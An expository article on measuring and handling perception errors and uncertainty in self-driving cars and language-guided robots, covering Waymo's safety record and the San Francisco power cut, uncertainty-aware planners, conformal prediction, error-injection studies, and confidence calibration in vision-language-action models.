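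Researchers outside Waymo have also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo started there last, so few of the miles probably come from Austin, and the higher rate may be due to chance.

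Several criticisms concern the comparison with human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison using data through December 2025 relies on human crash rates for surface streets, so it is little guide to safety on freeways, where its cars later entered closed lanes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives better than an attentive person.

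Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) argues that the true gap between Waymo's crash rate and human drivers' is probably larger, because human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. If Waymo's benchmark left out those crashes, including them would raise the 82% reduction in injuries to 88%. But if the benchmark already includes an estimate for them, adding them would count them twice.

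Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would measure safety, not the accuracy of the car's beliefs. The count includes crashes in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo, even though the software made no error, and it misses cases in which a car fails to see a cyclist who happens to swerve away. It would also miss the close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and the disruptions to emergency services that a CNN investigation described (Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). Waymo's low rate is good evidence that its cars' false beliefs seldom lead to injuries. That could be because the cars have few false beliefs, because they drive slowly enough to correct them, or both.

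### Rare events and the rule of three

A fleet with no events of some kind can still have a high underlying rate. If events occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when

$$rn=\ln 20\approx 3,\quad\text{so the 95\% upper bound is}\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an event has not happened in a given number of miles, statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate is below about three per that many miles. They call this the rule of three. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles before one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. That record ruled out only rates above one such event per 1.7 million miles, about six times the highest rate Cruise later estimated.

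Measuring the rate of fatal crashes takes far more driving. A fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US average. At four million miles a week, that would take almost a year and a half. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 470 million miles. The company also keeps updating its software, so many of those miles would have been driven by versions it no longer uses.

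For errors that happen only in certain situations, n should be the number of times the car has encountered those situations. A car that has handled 60 stopped school buses correctly could still fail at one in 20 stopped school buses, however many million miles it has driven elsewhere. The rule also assumes that the encounters are independent, so many cars with the same software passing the same spot add little evidence, as with Waymo's closed lanes.

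### Requests for remote help

A driverless car can't hand control to a test driver, but it can ask a person in a remote office for help. If companies published these requests, they would be the closest thing to a public record of when the cars' software was uncertain. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward Markey's office, says he asked seven US companies how often their cars received help, and all seven refused to say. May Mobility argued that the numbers would be misleading because companies don't measure help in a standard way.

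The companies were more open about what the helpers do. Most of them let remote staff give only information or advice, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter to Markey states that the company's cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Some requests only check whether the car is clean or occupied, and others go out even though the car could confidently proceed. A raw count of requests would therefore exaggerate how often the cars were unsure.

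Waymo's staffing sets a loose upper limit on how often people answer its cars' requests for help. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week (Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026)). If every answer took half a minute and agents never paused, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every three miles, so the real number must be lower, perhaps much lower.

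Waymo also told Markey that its cars now make far fewer requests for help per mile. That could mean the cars interpret more situations correctly, or that Waymo has lowered the confidence level required to proceed without help. To find out which, we would need to know how often the cars were wrong when they didn't request help. Researchers who train robots to request help face the same trade-off between fewer requests and fewer mistakes.

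Requesting remote help also doesn't guarantee that a car ends up with a correct belief. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The request was reasonable, but the agent's answer replaced the car's uncertainty with a false belief. This case supports Koopman's argument in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the safety of the car and the remote assistant should be judged together.

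### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request for confirmation and wait for the answer before proceeding. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports few problems from noon, when the first signals failed, until about 5 p.m. Then requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

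Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a less favourable account. It says Waymo's cars needed manual retrieval at least 63 times, and at least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The authority also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Its figure for retrievals fits Waymo's, since 63 is about 4% of 1,593. Waymo's filing mentions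 two cars that emergency workers had to move, but not the delayed ambulance.

Most of the cars seem to have had the right belief. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been only about one long stop for every four or five crossings. But too many cars asked for confirmation at the same time, and even slightly more requests than agents can answer is enough to block intersections across a city. If 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute and 150 arrive each minute, 600 cars are waiting after an hour, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent.

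A request for help causes little trouble when one car makes it, but more when hundreds make it at once. Waymo did not account for this in its rule. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He later said in an interview with Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that identical software reacts to a strange situation the same way in every car, whereas human drivers react in different ways. Even if 98% of 1,000 cars handle the situation, 20 don't, and those 20 may all be on the same few streets.

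This also limits what Waymo's earlier record could show. The company had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, and its confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts, but its fleet had probably never met an outage of this size.

Waymo has since given staff a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so the cars don't need to ask for help at every dark signal (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is sound reasoning, because a signal that looks dark is much more likely to be dead during a power cut. But if one signal in the area still works and glare hides its light from the camera, the car will have less reason to doubt its false belief that the signal is dead, and may drive into cross traffic that has a green light.

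Waymo at first refused to give the regulator the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number three weeks later but maintained that similar data in its quarterly reports are confidential. At a hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### Measuring confident error directly

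Disengagements, crashes and requests all miss the case in which a car is sure, wrong and lucky. To measure confident error, one would count the decisions that a system made with confidence above some level c, such as 99%, and find out how many rested on a false belief:

$$E(c)=\frac{\text{decisions made with confidence above } c \text{ on a false belief}}{\text{all decisions made with confidence above } c}.$$

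The measure has to count "the lane ahead is clear" as a belief, or it would leave out every missed object. Companies should also break the result down by conditions such as glare and by how much harm each error could have done.

Companies could estimate E(c) from recordings they already have. They would sample moments at random, including uneventful ones, and have people label what was really there, using later frames that the car had not yet seen. Comparing these labels with the logged beliefs would reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. This would take a lot of labelling, because by the rule of three, showing that fewer than one confident decision in 100,000 is wrong takes 300,000 independent examples with no errors.

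No company or regulator appears to publish an error rate for confident decisions by cars on public roads. The closest data would be the counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses that NHTSA has requested from Tesla, but these would give that error rate only if Tesla also recorded how confident the system was in each decision.

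## Experiments on planners that take uncertainty into account

In a simulator, unlike on public roads, researchers know exactly what is in the scene, and they can rerun it with different planners to find out whether accounting for uncertainty makes the driving safer. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison using nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions changed what it met next, and the simulated traffic reacted to the car.

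### Passing on doubts about an object's class

The planner in this study received its predictions from one of two nearly identical neural networks. One network uses only the movements of each road user. The other, developed by Ivanovic and colleagues, also uses the detector's probability for every class, not just the most likely label.

The earlier example of an object that is 60% likely to be a vehicle, 30% a cyclist and 10% a pedestrian shows why those probabilities can matter. Suppose the chances that each of these would enter the car's path within three seconds are 0.1%, 2% and 20%. The overall chance is then

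$$0.6\times 0.001+0.3\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.2\approx 2.7\%.$$

A planner that receives only the label "vehicle" would use 0.1%. Three-quarters of the risk comes from the least likely class. But giving the planner the class probabilities doesn't help if the software doesn't expect any of the likely classes to cross the road, as in Tempe.

### Limiting the probability of a collision

Many planners use a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a collision to stay below a limit ε. This fixes the acceptable risk in advance, whereas an action threshold depends on how the harm of a crash compares with the harm of braking. The planner then looks for the best path within the limit.

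To apply the constraint quickly, planners turn it into a safety margin. Suppose the error in another car's predicted position follows a bell curve with the same spread σ in every direction. The true position then lies within a distance

$$r=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\varepsilon}$$

of the predicted one with probability 1 − ε. With σ = 0.5 metres, a 1% limit gives a margin of 1.5 metres, and a 0.01% limit gives 2.1 metres. The planner adds the dimensions of both cars and keeps out of the resulting area. Shah and colleagues use a version that allows for different spreads in different directions.

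A hundredfold reduction in risk requires only 60 centimetres of extra distance here because large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. Real detectors sometimes misplace an object by several metres, and the formula then greatly understates the risk. The limit also applies separately to each vehicle at each time step, so with five other vehicles and ten time steps, a 1% limit could add up to a 50% risk over the whole plan.

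### Keeping a way out

Contingency planning lets a planner prepare for several things a road user might do without immediately reacting to the worst one. The planner makes a separate plan for each possibility but requires all the plans to begin with the same action.

A car might be travelling at 15 metres per second, 40 metres before a junction where another car may pull out. If it takes 0.4 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 22 metres to stop. It can keep its speed for 1.2 seconds and still stop before the junction if the other car pulls out. A planner that prepared only for the most likely future might drive on until it was too late to stop, while one that assumed the worst would brake at once.

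In the planner used by Shah and colleagues, the plans share only their first step, which lasts 0.3 or 0.8 seconds. This assumes that the car will know what other road users are doing by the next step. If the car is still uncertain then, it may have to brake harder than if it had slowed early. The planner also checks only a few combinations of what different road users might do. Five road users with five possible futures each have 3,125 joint futures, and the planner would check five of them.

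### Results on nuPlan

The study also included a simple baseline that predicts everyone will keep their current speed and direction. The table gives the results for plans that look eight seconds ahead.

| | Network without class probabilities | Network with class probabilities | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between true path and best of five predictions | 4.7 m | 5.7 m | 3.9 m |
| Calibration error of predictions | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
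| Progress compared with an expert driver | 43% | 68% | 77% |
| Time to collision at current speeds | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 1.7 s |
| Overall driving score (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The network with class probabilities led to much better driving than the network without them. Its overall score was 0.24 higher, a gap more than three times the standard error. Its lead over the constant-speed baseline is small enough to be due to chance. With three-second plans, it scored higher than the other network (0.72 against 0.64) but made less progress (73% against 85%). Both of those differences could also be due to chance.

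The result is weaker evidence for passing uncertainty to the planner than it seems, because nuPlan doesn't contain class probabilities. Shah and colleagues trained both networks on another dataset that does, but neither network received any information about class uncertainty during the driving tests. The benefit must therefore have come either from training or from some other difference between the two trained networks.

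Shah and colleagues attribute the better driving to better calibration, but the two networks had the same calibration error. The network with class probabilities gave more probability to what road users actually did, even though its best guesses were further off. For this planner, a good spread of possibilities seems to have mattered more than an accurate best guess.

The researchers also scaled the predicted uncertainty up and down. Cutting the variance to a third raised the better network's progress from 60% to 68% but reduced the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. Multiplying the variance by five lowered the overall score from 0.73 to 0.64 without increasing the time to collision. The other network scored no higher than 0.58 at any setting, suggesting that wider safety margins help little when they are placed around wrong predictions.

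### Doubts that don't change the plan

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* tests its rule of consulting a larger model only when the answer is likely to improve the plan. Besides testing the short route described earlier, the researchers ran 30 slower simulations for each number of unfamiliar objects on the road. The table shows average journey times in seconds for the successful runs.

| Unfamiliar objects | Never asks | Asks at fixed intervals | Asks when the plan could improve |
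|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.4 |

Choosing when to ask saved time only when there were two unfamiliar objects. It also raised the success rate by just over six percentage points, or about two runs in 30, compared with the next-best method. The gain was larger at a simulated crossroads with a slow truck, where the car asked at a useful moment, overtook the truck and finished in 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4. The faster time isn't evidence that the car drove more safely.

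More seriously, when the method estimates the value of an answer, it moves the detected objects around within their likely positions but never adds an object that the detector missed. It also relies on low confidence to flag unfamiliar objects for further checks. In the test images, 39% of detections of unfamiliar objects scored too high to be flagged, although these confident errors most need checking.

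### Conformal prediction

The margins discussed so far depend on the software's own estimate of its error. Conformal prediction instead sets a margin using errors measured on held-out data, and it doesn't require them to follow a bell curve. To get a margin that holds with probability 1 − α, one sorts n past errors from smallest to largest and takes the error with rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

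where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a car has predicted the positions of 20 pedestrians one second ahead, with these errors in metres:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.9, 3.1

For a 90% margin, k is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. The 19th smallest error is 1.9 metres, so the planner stays at least that far from each predicted position, plus the size of the car and the pedestrian.

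If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 19th-smallest old error is at least 19/21, or 90.5%. A 99% margin would need at least 99 past errors, because with only 20 the formula requires the 21st-smallest, which doesn't exist.

This guarantee is an average over many possible sets of 20 errors. For any one set, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 75% to 99%. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so if a tenth of all cases occur in fog, a margin could meet the 90% target while failing in every foggy case.

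Missed objects are harder to include because they have no predicted position and so no measured error. Each miss can be counted as an infinite error, but two misses among the 20 pedestrians would then make the 90% margin infinite, and the car couldn't move.

Conformal prediction assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Successive video frames of one pedestrian break this assumption because an error in one frame tends to recur in the next. A planner can instead treat the largest error along a whole predicted path as a single data point, which also gives a margin that covers the entire path.

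A deeper problem is that the car's own actions change the prediction errors. Suppose engineers collect the 20 errors while a car drives slowly. A margin of only 1.9 metres allows the planner to choose a higher speed, so it has to predict pedestrians from further away and the errors grow. Pedestrians may also jump back or hurry when a car approaches quickly. The 90% guarantee no longer applies, because the margin was calculated from errors collected at the lower speed. If the engineers measure again and widen the margin, the car slows down and the errors change once more.

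Engineers can repeat this process until the margin and the driving stop changing, though that may never happen. They can also widen the margin after each error that exceeds it and narrow it slightly after each success. This can keep the long-run failure rate near its target even when the data aren't exchangeable, but the margin widens only after a failure. Robotics researchers also use conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

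### Planning for people the car can't see

A planner can also account for road users it has no evidence of, such as a child behind a parked van. It first works out which areas are hidden from the car's sensors. It then places an imaginary road user at the edge of each area and calculates how soon that road user could reach the car's path. It chooses a speed that would leave enough room to stop.

If the far end of a parked van is 12 metres ahead, a car with the same reaction time and braking as before can stop within that distance from 38 km/h. It must have slowed to 15 km/h when the far end is 3 metres away, and to 7 km/h at 1 metre. A car that strictly followed this rule would crawl past every parked van, much like a robot that freezes in a crowd.

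Planners can relax the rule by allowing for the time it takes a person to walk from behind the van into the car's path. They can also assign a probability to someone being hidden there. If one van in 2,000 hides someone about to step out, a planner using the penalties from the earlier example of slowing and stopping would slow down but not stop.

This method works only if the car can identify the areas hidden from its sensors. It doesn't help when a pedestrian is in clear view and the detector reports an empty road.

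### Coping with missed detections

Yan and colleagues tested what happens when a car following another vehicle repeatedly loses track of it. They designed a controller for known rates of missed detection and compared it with three existing kinds of controller. Misses lasted a quarter of a second on average. The car failed to detect the vehicle 11% of the time in the easier tests and 43% of the time in the hardest.

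All four controllers kept the car stable when misses were rare and the vehicle ahead drove at a constant speed. In the hardest test, where the speed of the vehicle ahead also varied, only the new controller kept the car stable. The other three failed, with collisions after a few seconds. These results come from 500 simulated runs per controller.

The experiment shows that a controller can cope with frequent gaps in perception if its design allows for them. But the new controller has separate settings for normal operation and for misses, so it needs a signal that a miss is happening. It also still receives an estimate of the other vehicle's relative speed during a miss. The Ford in Philadelphia had neither the signal nor the estimate when it detected no vehicle ahead. Another limit, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge, is that they assume the error rates are known in advance, although weather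 and lighting can change them.

### SUPER-AD and doubts about the road

Uncertainty about the road itself can also guide a planner. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, built an end-to-end system that uses only cameras and draws a map of the ground around the car. For each point on the map, it estimates a probability p that the car can drive there, averaged over several random samples of the network's output. It then measures the doubt H, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and rises to 1 when p is 0.5, and calculates a score:

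$$S=p(1-H)+0.5H.$$

A point with p = 0.99 scores 0.95, while one with p = 0.9 scores 0.71. Each possible path gets the score of its worst point, and the planner favours paths with high scores. Since H depends only on p, the formula ranks points in the same order as p does, but moderate uncertainty lowers a path's score more than it would if p were the score.

Ryu and colleagues tested the system on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real driving scenes scored out of 100. It scored 84.3 on the full test set, against 84.0 for the best of the rival systems, which use both cameras and lidar. Its lead was larger on a selection of difficult scenes, where it scored 69.7 against 67.3. The human driver scored almost 90 on both.

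By adding parts one at a time, the researchers also measured how much each contributed on the difficult scenes.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera system without the map | 59.7 |
| With the map | 66.6 |
| With the map and its uncertainty | 69.2 |
| With the map and training to follow lanes | 67.8 |
| With all of these | 69.7 |

The map brought most of the improvement, and including its uncertainty added only 2 to 2.6 points. Adding uncertainty to the version with lane training also lowered its progress score from 84.8 to 83.3, a trade-off one would expect from a more cautious planner. An alternative that attached uncertainty to the road's boundary lines instead of to every point scored 59.0, slightly worse than having no map.

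NAVSIM can't show how the benefits and drawbacks develop over a drive, because the other road users don't react to the car. For example, a cautious car that provokes others to overtake would look the same as one that doesn't.

### Injecting errors into a simulation

Researchers can study perception errors by adding them to a simulation. One way is to alter the raw sensor data, for example by simulating rain on a camera lens. Another is to use a perception error model, which alters only the list of objects that the planner receives.

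To build such a model, engineers run a detector on labelled recordings and compare its output with the labels. They then estimate how often the detector misses objects, how far it misplaces them and how these errors vary with distance or weather. In the simulation, the model adds random errors drawn from these estimates to the true list of objects and passes the altered list to the planner. Yan and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a simulation with realistic errors may not need realistic images.

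How long errors last is crucial. Suppose a detector running ten times a second misses a pedestrian 10% of the time. If every miss is independent, the chance that it misses her for the whole of a given second is one in ten billion. But if misses last a second on average, a miss of at least a second occurs about every 27 seconds. A model of the detector's errors that has the right error rate but the wrong durations can therefore make a dangerous car look safe.

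Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that some error models can't produce phantom objects because they only alter objects that exist. They tested phantom objects and five other kinds of error in 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had the right of way. About half the runs had no injected errors, for comparison.

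Missed vehicles, blind areas, phantom vehicles, delays and a rotated camera view all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Misjudging every vehicle's distance by the same proportion brought the car closer to them but didn't significantly increase collisions. Phantom vehicles caused crashes and not only needless stops, possibly because a car that reacts to a phantom crosses at a worse moment. The study covers a single junction and one control system, so the ranking of errors could differ elsewhere.

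### Which errors reach the brakes

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) traced errors from the sensors to the car's behaviour. The researchers simulated faults in the cameras and lidar of Apollo, a self-driving system developed by the Chinese company Baidu. They tested each fault in 100 scenarios and counted a violation if the car crashed, blocked others, broke certain traffic rules or failed to arrive, but only if it had none of these problems without the fault.

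| Fault | Violations with camera fault | Violations with lidar fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor moved out of place | 0.6 | 91 |
| Strong light | 28 | 66 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10 (rain), 23 (snow) | 86 |

These are averages over ten repetitions. A search procedure adjusted each fault to cause as much trouble as possible, so the results show what a fault can do, not how often it would cause harm on the road. Apollo coped well with a misted camera lens because the lidar still measured distances correctly. A tilted lidar gave it wrong distances that the camera couldn't correct. Colour errors caused trouble only at traffic lights, where Apollo mistook green for red in a reddish image and yellow for green in a yellowish one.

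Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on deliberate sensor disturbances and defences against them. They found that an error usually has to last several frames to cause hard braking or a crash, because tracking software smooths out brief ones. It also has to make an object appear or disappear close to the car's path. If the car combines data from several sensors, the error has to survive that combination too, but only four of the 59 types of disturbance to detection or localization had been tested on such systems.

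Other errors, such as a misread traffic sign or a wrong prediction, may matter only when another vehicle is in a particular position. Apollo may not predict any movement for an object that is barely moving, so an error that seems dangerous in a simplified test can have no effect in the full system. But well-placed errors often do affect driving. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) found that shifting a vehicle's perceived position from the next lane into the car's own lane caused needless braking on nine of 12 clear roads in a closed-loop simulation.

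Tracking and sensor fusion remove many perception errors that are brief or that other sensors contradict. The errors that remain tend to be stable and consistent, like good evidence. If a planner's confidence estimate is based on disagreement between frames or sensors, it will therefore be least useful for some of the most dangerous errors.

### From the simulator to a real car

Simulations that alter the list of detected objects don't simulate the sensors. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), which tests planners this way, describes its corrupted data as a stand-in for poor perception and not a realistic simulation of sensors. If rain hides a pedestrian and shifts where the system perceives the lane markings at the same time, a model that draws those errors separately will rarely produce both together.

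The Apollo researchers checked some of their simulation results on a real car. They covered part of a camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a bright light at both sensors. On average, the real car repeated 60% to 62% of the simulated violations with the camera faults, about 80% with the lidar faults and 92% with the light. Simulation therefore predicted many real failures, but it also produced false alarms. The researchers repeated only cases in which the simulated car had failed, so they couldn't tell how often a real car would fail where the simulated one had driven safely.

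## Experiments on robots guided by language and vision models

Driving systems such as Apollo keep a list of detected objects, which researchers can compare with the real scene. Many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language. In some, a language model writes a plan, such as "open the drawer, then put the cup in it", and other software carries out each step. Others use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Like some end-to-end driving networks, it may not list the objects it detects, so researchers have to infer its beliefs from its movements or from numbers inside the network.

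### Plans for objects that aren't there

Language models that write plans are easier to check, because their input and output are both text. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested 12 of them. Each model received an instruction and a written list of the objects in a simulated scene. It then had to write goals for the robot, for example that the soap should be inside the washing machine. The researchers altered ordinary tasks in four ways:

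- **Distractor:** they added an absent object to the instruction, such as a printer to avoid while shelving books.
- **Removal:** they deleted an object that the task needed from the list.
- **Synonym:** they renamed objects in the list, for example from "bucket" to "pail".
- **Contradiction:** they swapped the list for one from an unrelated scene, which contained nothing the task needed.

The table shows how often the models' goals mentioned an object that was not on the list or, in the synonym test, used an object's old name. These results come from VirtualHome, the harder of two simulated environments.

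| Model | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 37% | 27% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 47% | 22% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 31% | 27% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 46% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 51% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 8% | 7% | 20% |

The larger models almost always ignored an absent object that was irrelevant to the task, but most of them still made plans that relied on missing objects when the task needed them. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned fewer absent objects in the contradiction test with step-by-step reasoning switched off (47%). In the other environment, where instructions describe simple movements, no model's rate exceeded 29% in any test. All these models are old by now, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models do.

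Some of the counted errors are harmless. One model, told to avoid a printer that wasn't there, wrote a goal of not touching it, which counts as a hallucination but would do no damage. Writing "bucket" for "pail" could confuse later software, but it is a naming mistake rather than a false belief about what is in the room.

To illustrate the danger, Chakraborty and colleagues imagine a robot that has to put knives in a dishwasher when the kitchen doesn't have one. It might leave the knives in an empty cabinet or press buttons on a bare wall. This did not happen in the experiment, which ended once the goals were written.

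Expecting a dishwasher would not always be unreasonable, because the instruction is itself evidence that there is one. Suppose that 99% of people who mention a dishwasher have one, and that the robot's camera software misses 5% of dishwashers. If the list doesn't include a dishwasher, the chance that there is one anyway is

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.05}{0.99\times 0.05+0.01}\approx 83\%.$$

The robot should then look again or ask, since it still doesn't know where the dishwasher is. The experiment treats the list as complete, so it doesn't test whether models can weigh an instruction against imperfect perception.

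A short program could reject any plan that names an object missing from the list, but it would not catch every bad plan. One model, asked to stroke a cat, wrote that there was no cat and that the goal could not be fulfilled, then set the robot the goal of picking up a pair of trousers. Another turned on the shower because there was no washing machine. The first model was right about the cat, so its error was a planner fault.

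Feedback reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. In the contradiction test, three of the smaller models mentioned 66% to 71% of the absent objects. After the researchers told them which objects were missing, the models revised their goals but still mentioned 25% to 42%. HEAL did not measure how confident the models were, so it is evidence of false beliefs and bad plans but not of overconfidence.

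### Reading confidence from movements

If a vision-language-action model chooses movements the way a language model chooses words, its probabilities can be used to measure its confidence. OpenVLA, a widely used example, describes each movement with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. For each number, it assigns probabilities to a set of possible values and picks the most likely one. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the seven chosen values and treat the result as the robot's confidence that it will complete the task. If the gripper's value has a probability of 99% and the other six have 90% each, the confidence is about 91%.

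This number measures the network's confidence in its next movement, which can differ from its chance of success. Confidence may be low because two ways to grasp a cup are equally good, or high even though the robot has just dropped the cup. Zollo and Zemel therefore tested whether the number predicts success, using LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Each row of the table covers 500 attempts by OpenVLA, with confidence measured before the first movement.

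| Tasks | Success rate | Calibration error | Calibration error with 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 88% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Different positions | 83% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Different goals | 76% | 15.1% | 11.6% |
| Longer tasks | 53% | 38.1% | Not tested |

OpenVLA's confidence was least reliable on the tasks it failed most often. It failed almost half of the longer tasks, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on them was about 91%. Another model, UniVLA, succeeded in 97% of attempts on one set of tasks but had a calibration error of 16%. Most of that error must have been underconfidence, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

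The last column shows the effect of a prompt ensemble. A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, for example replacing "pick up" with "grasp", and the robot's confidence is averaged over all the versions. The robot still follows the original wording. The method lowered OpenVLA's calibration error by between a quarter and two-fifths, but barely changed the error of a third model, MolmoAct. Averaging can only reduce the effects of wording, so if the network is too confident however the instruction is phrased, the average will also be too high.

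Rewording an instruction also affected the first arm movement OpenVLA chose, which stayed exactly the same in only 10% to 43% of comparisons, depending on the tasks. Most of the differences were small, and the gripper's action almost never changed.

Action-wise Platt scaling corrects each of the seven probabilities separately. Ordinary Platt scaling takes attempts with known outcomes and fits one curve that converts raw confidence into a probability of success. A single curve may fit badly because the network is not equally reliable in everything it controls. The gripper opens or closes in almost every training example, for instance, while large wrist rotations may be rare. Zollo and Zemel fit two numbers, α and β, for each of the seven probabilities p and average the results:

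$$c=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d p_d+\beta_d)}}.$$

Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the seven parts of a movement. Correcting the confidence for each part separately lowered the overall calibration error by almost 20% in some tests, compared with using one correction curve for all seven. Neither this correction nor the prompt ensemble makes the robot more successful, because both change only the confidence it reports.

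### Confidence during a task

A robot arm can often hover above an object while its cameras collect more evidence, which carries much less risk than a car driving on. In Zollo and Zemel's tests, OpenVLA's calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse again. The difference in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also largest around the midpoint. Late in a failed attempt, the network can assign high confidence to its next movement even though the task can no longer succeed.

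The researchers illustrated how a robot could use this with the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot if its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and the gripper was close to an object. In one attempt, confidence fell before the robot reached the bottle and knocked it over, so the rule might have prevented the accident. In another, the rule would have interrupted a successful grasp. The rule also relied on knowing how long each attempt would last, which a robot can't know in advance.

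### VLAConf and CalVLA

Many recent robot models generate smooth movements without choosing from a set of values, so they have no such probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how familiar a situation is to the model. It records the network's internal features at every step of successful demonstrations and assigns each step a random string of plus and minus ones. A small added network then learns to predict each step's string from its features.

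If a situation occurs only once, the added network can learn its string exactly. If it occurs n times with different strings, the best prediction is their average, and each number in that average has an expected square of 1/n. This is 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen 100 times, so large outputs indicate unfamiliar situations. A final step uses attempts with known outcomes to convert the outputs into a probability of success.

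On the π0.5 model, VLAConf had a calibration error of 6.2%. Predicting the average success rate for every attempt gave an error of only 1.7%, but it assigns the same confidence to successful and failed attempts. Given a random failed attempt and a random successful one, VLAConf gives the failed one lower confidence 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether this helps a robot decide when to hand over control. When an expert program briefly took over in the 10% of attempts with the highest estimated risk of failure, the success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, or 18 more successes in 300 attempts. Random help in 9% of attempts raised it only to 89.7%. The success rate was lower, at 92%, when the expert intervened in 30% of attempts. The researchers used recordings of complete attempts to choose which ones to help, so a working robot might choose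 less well.

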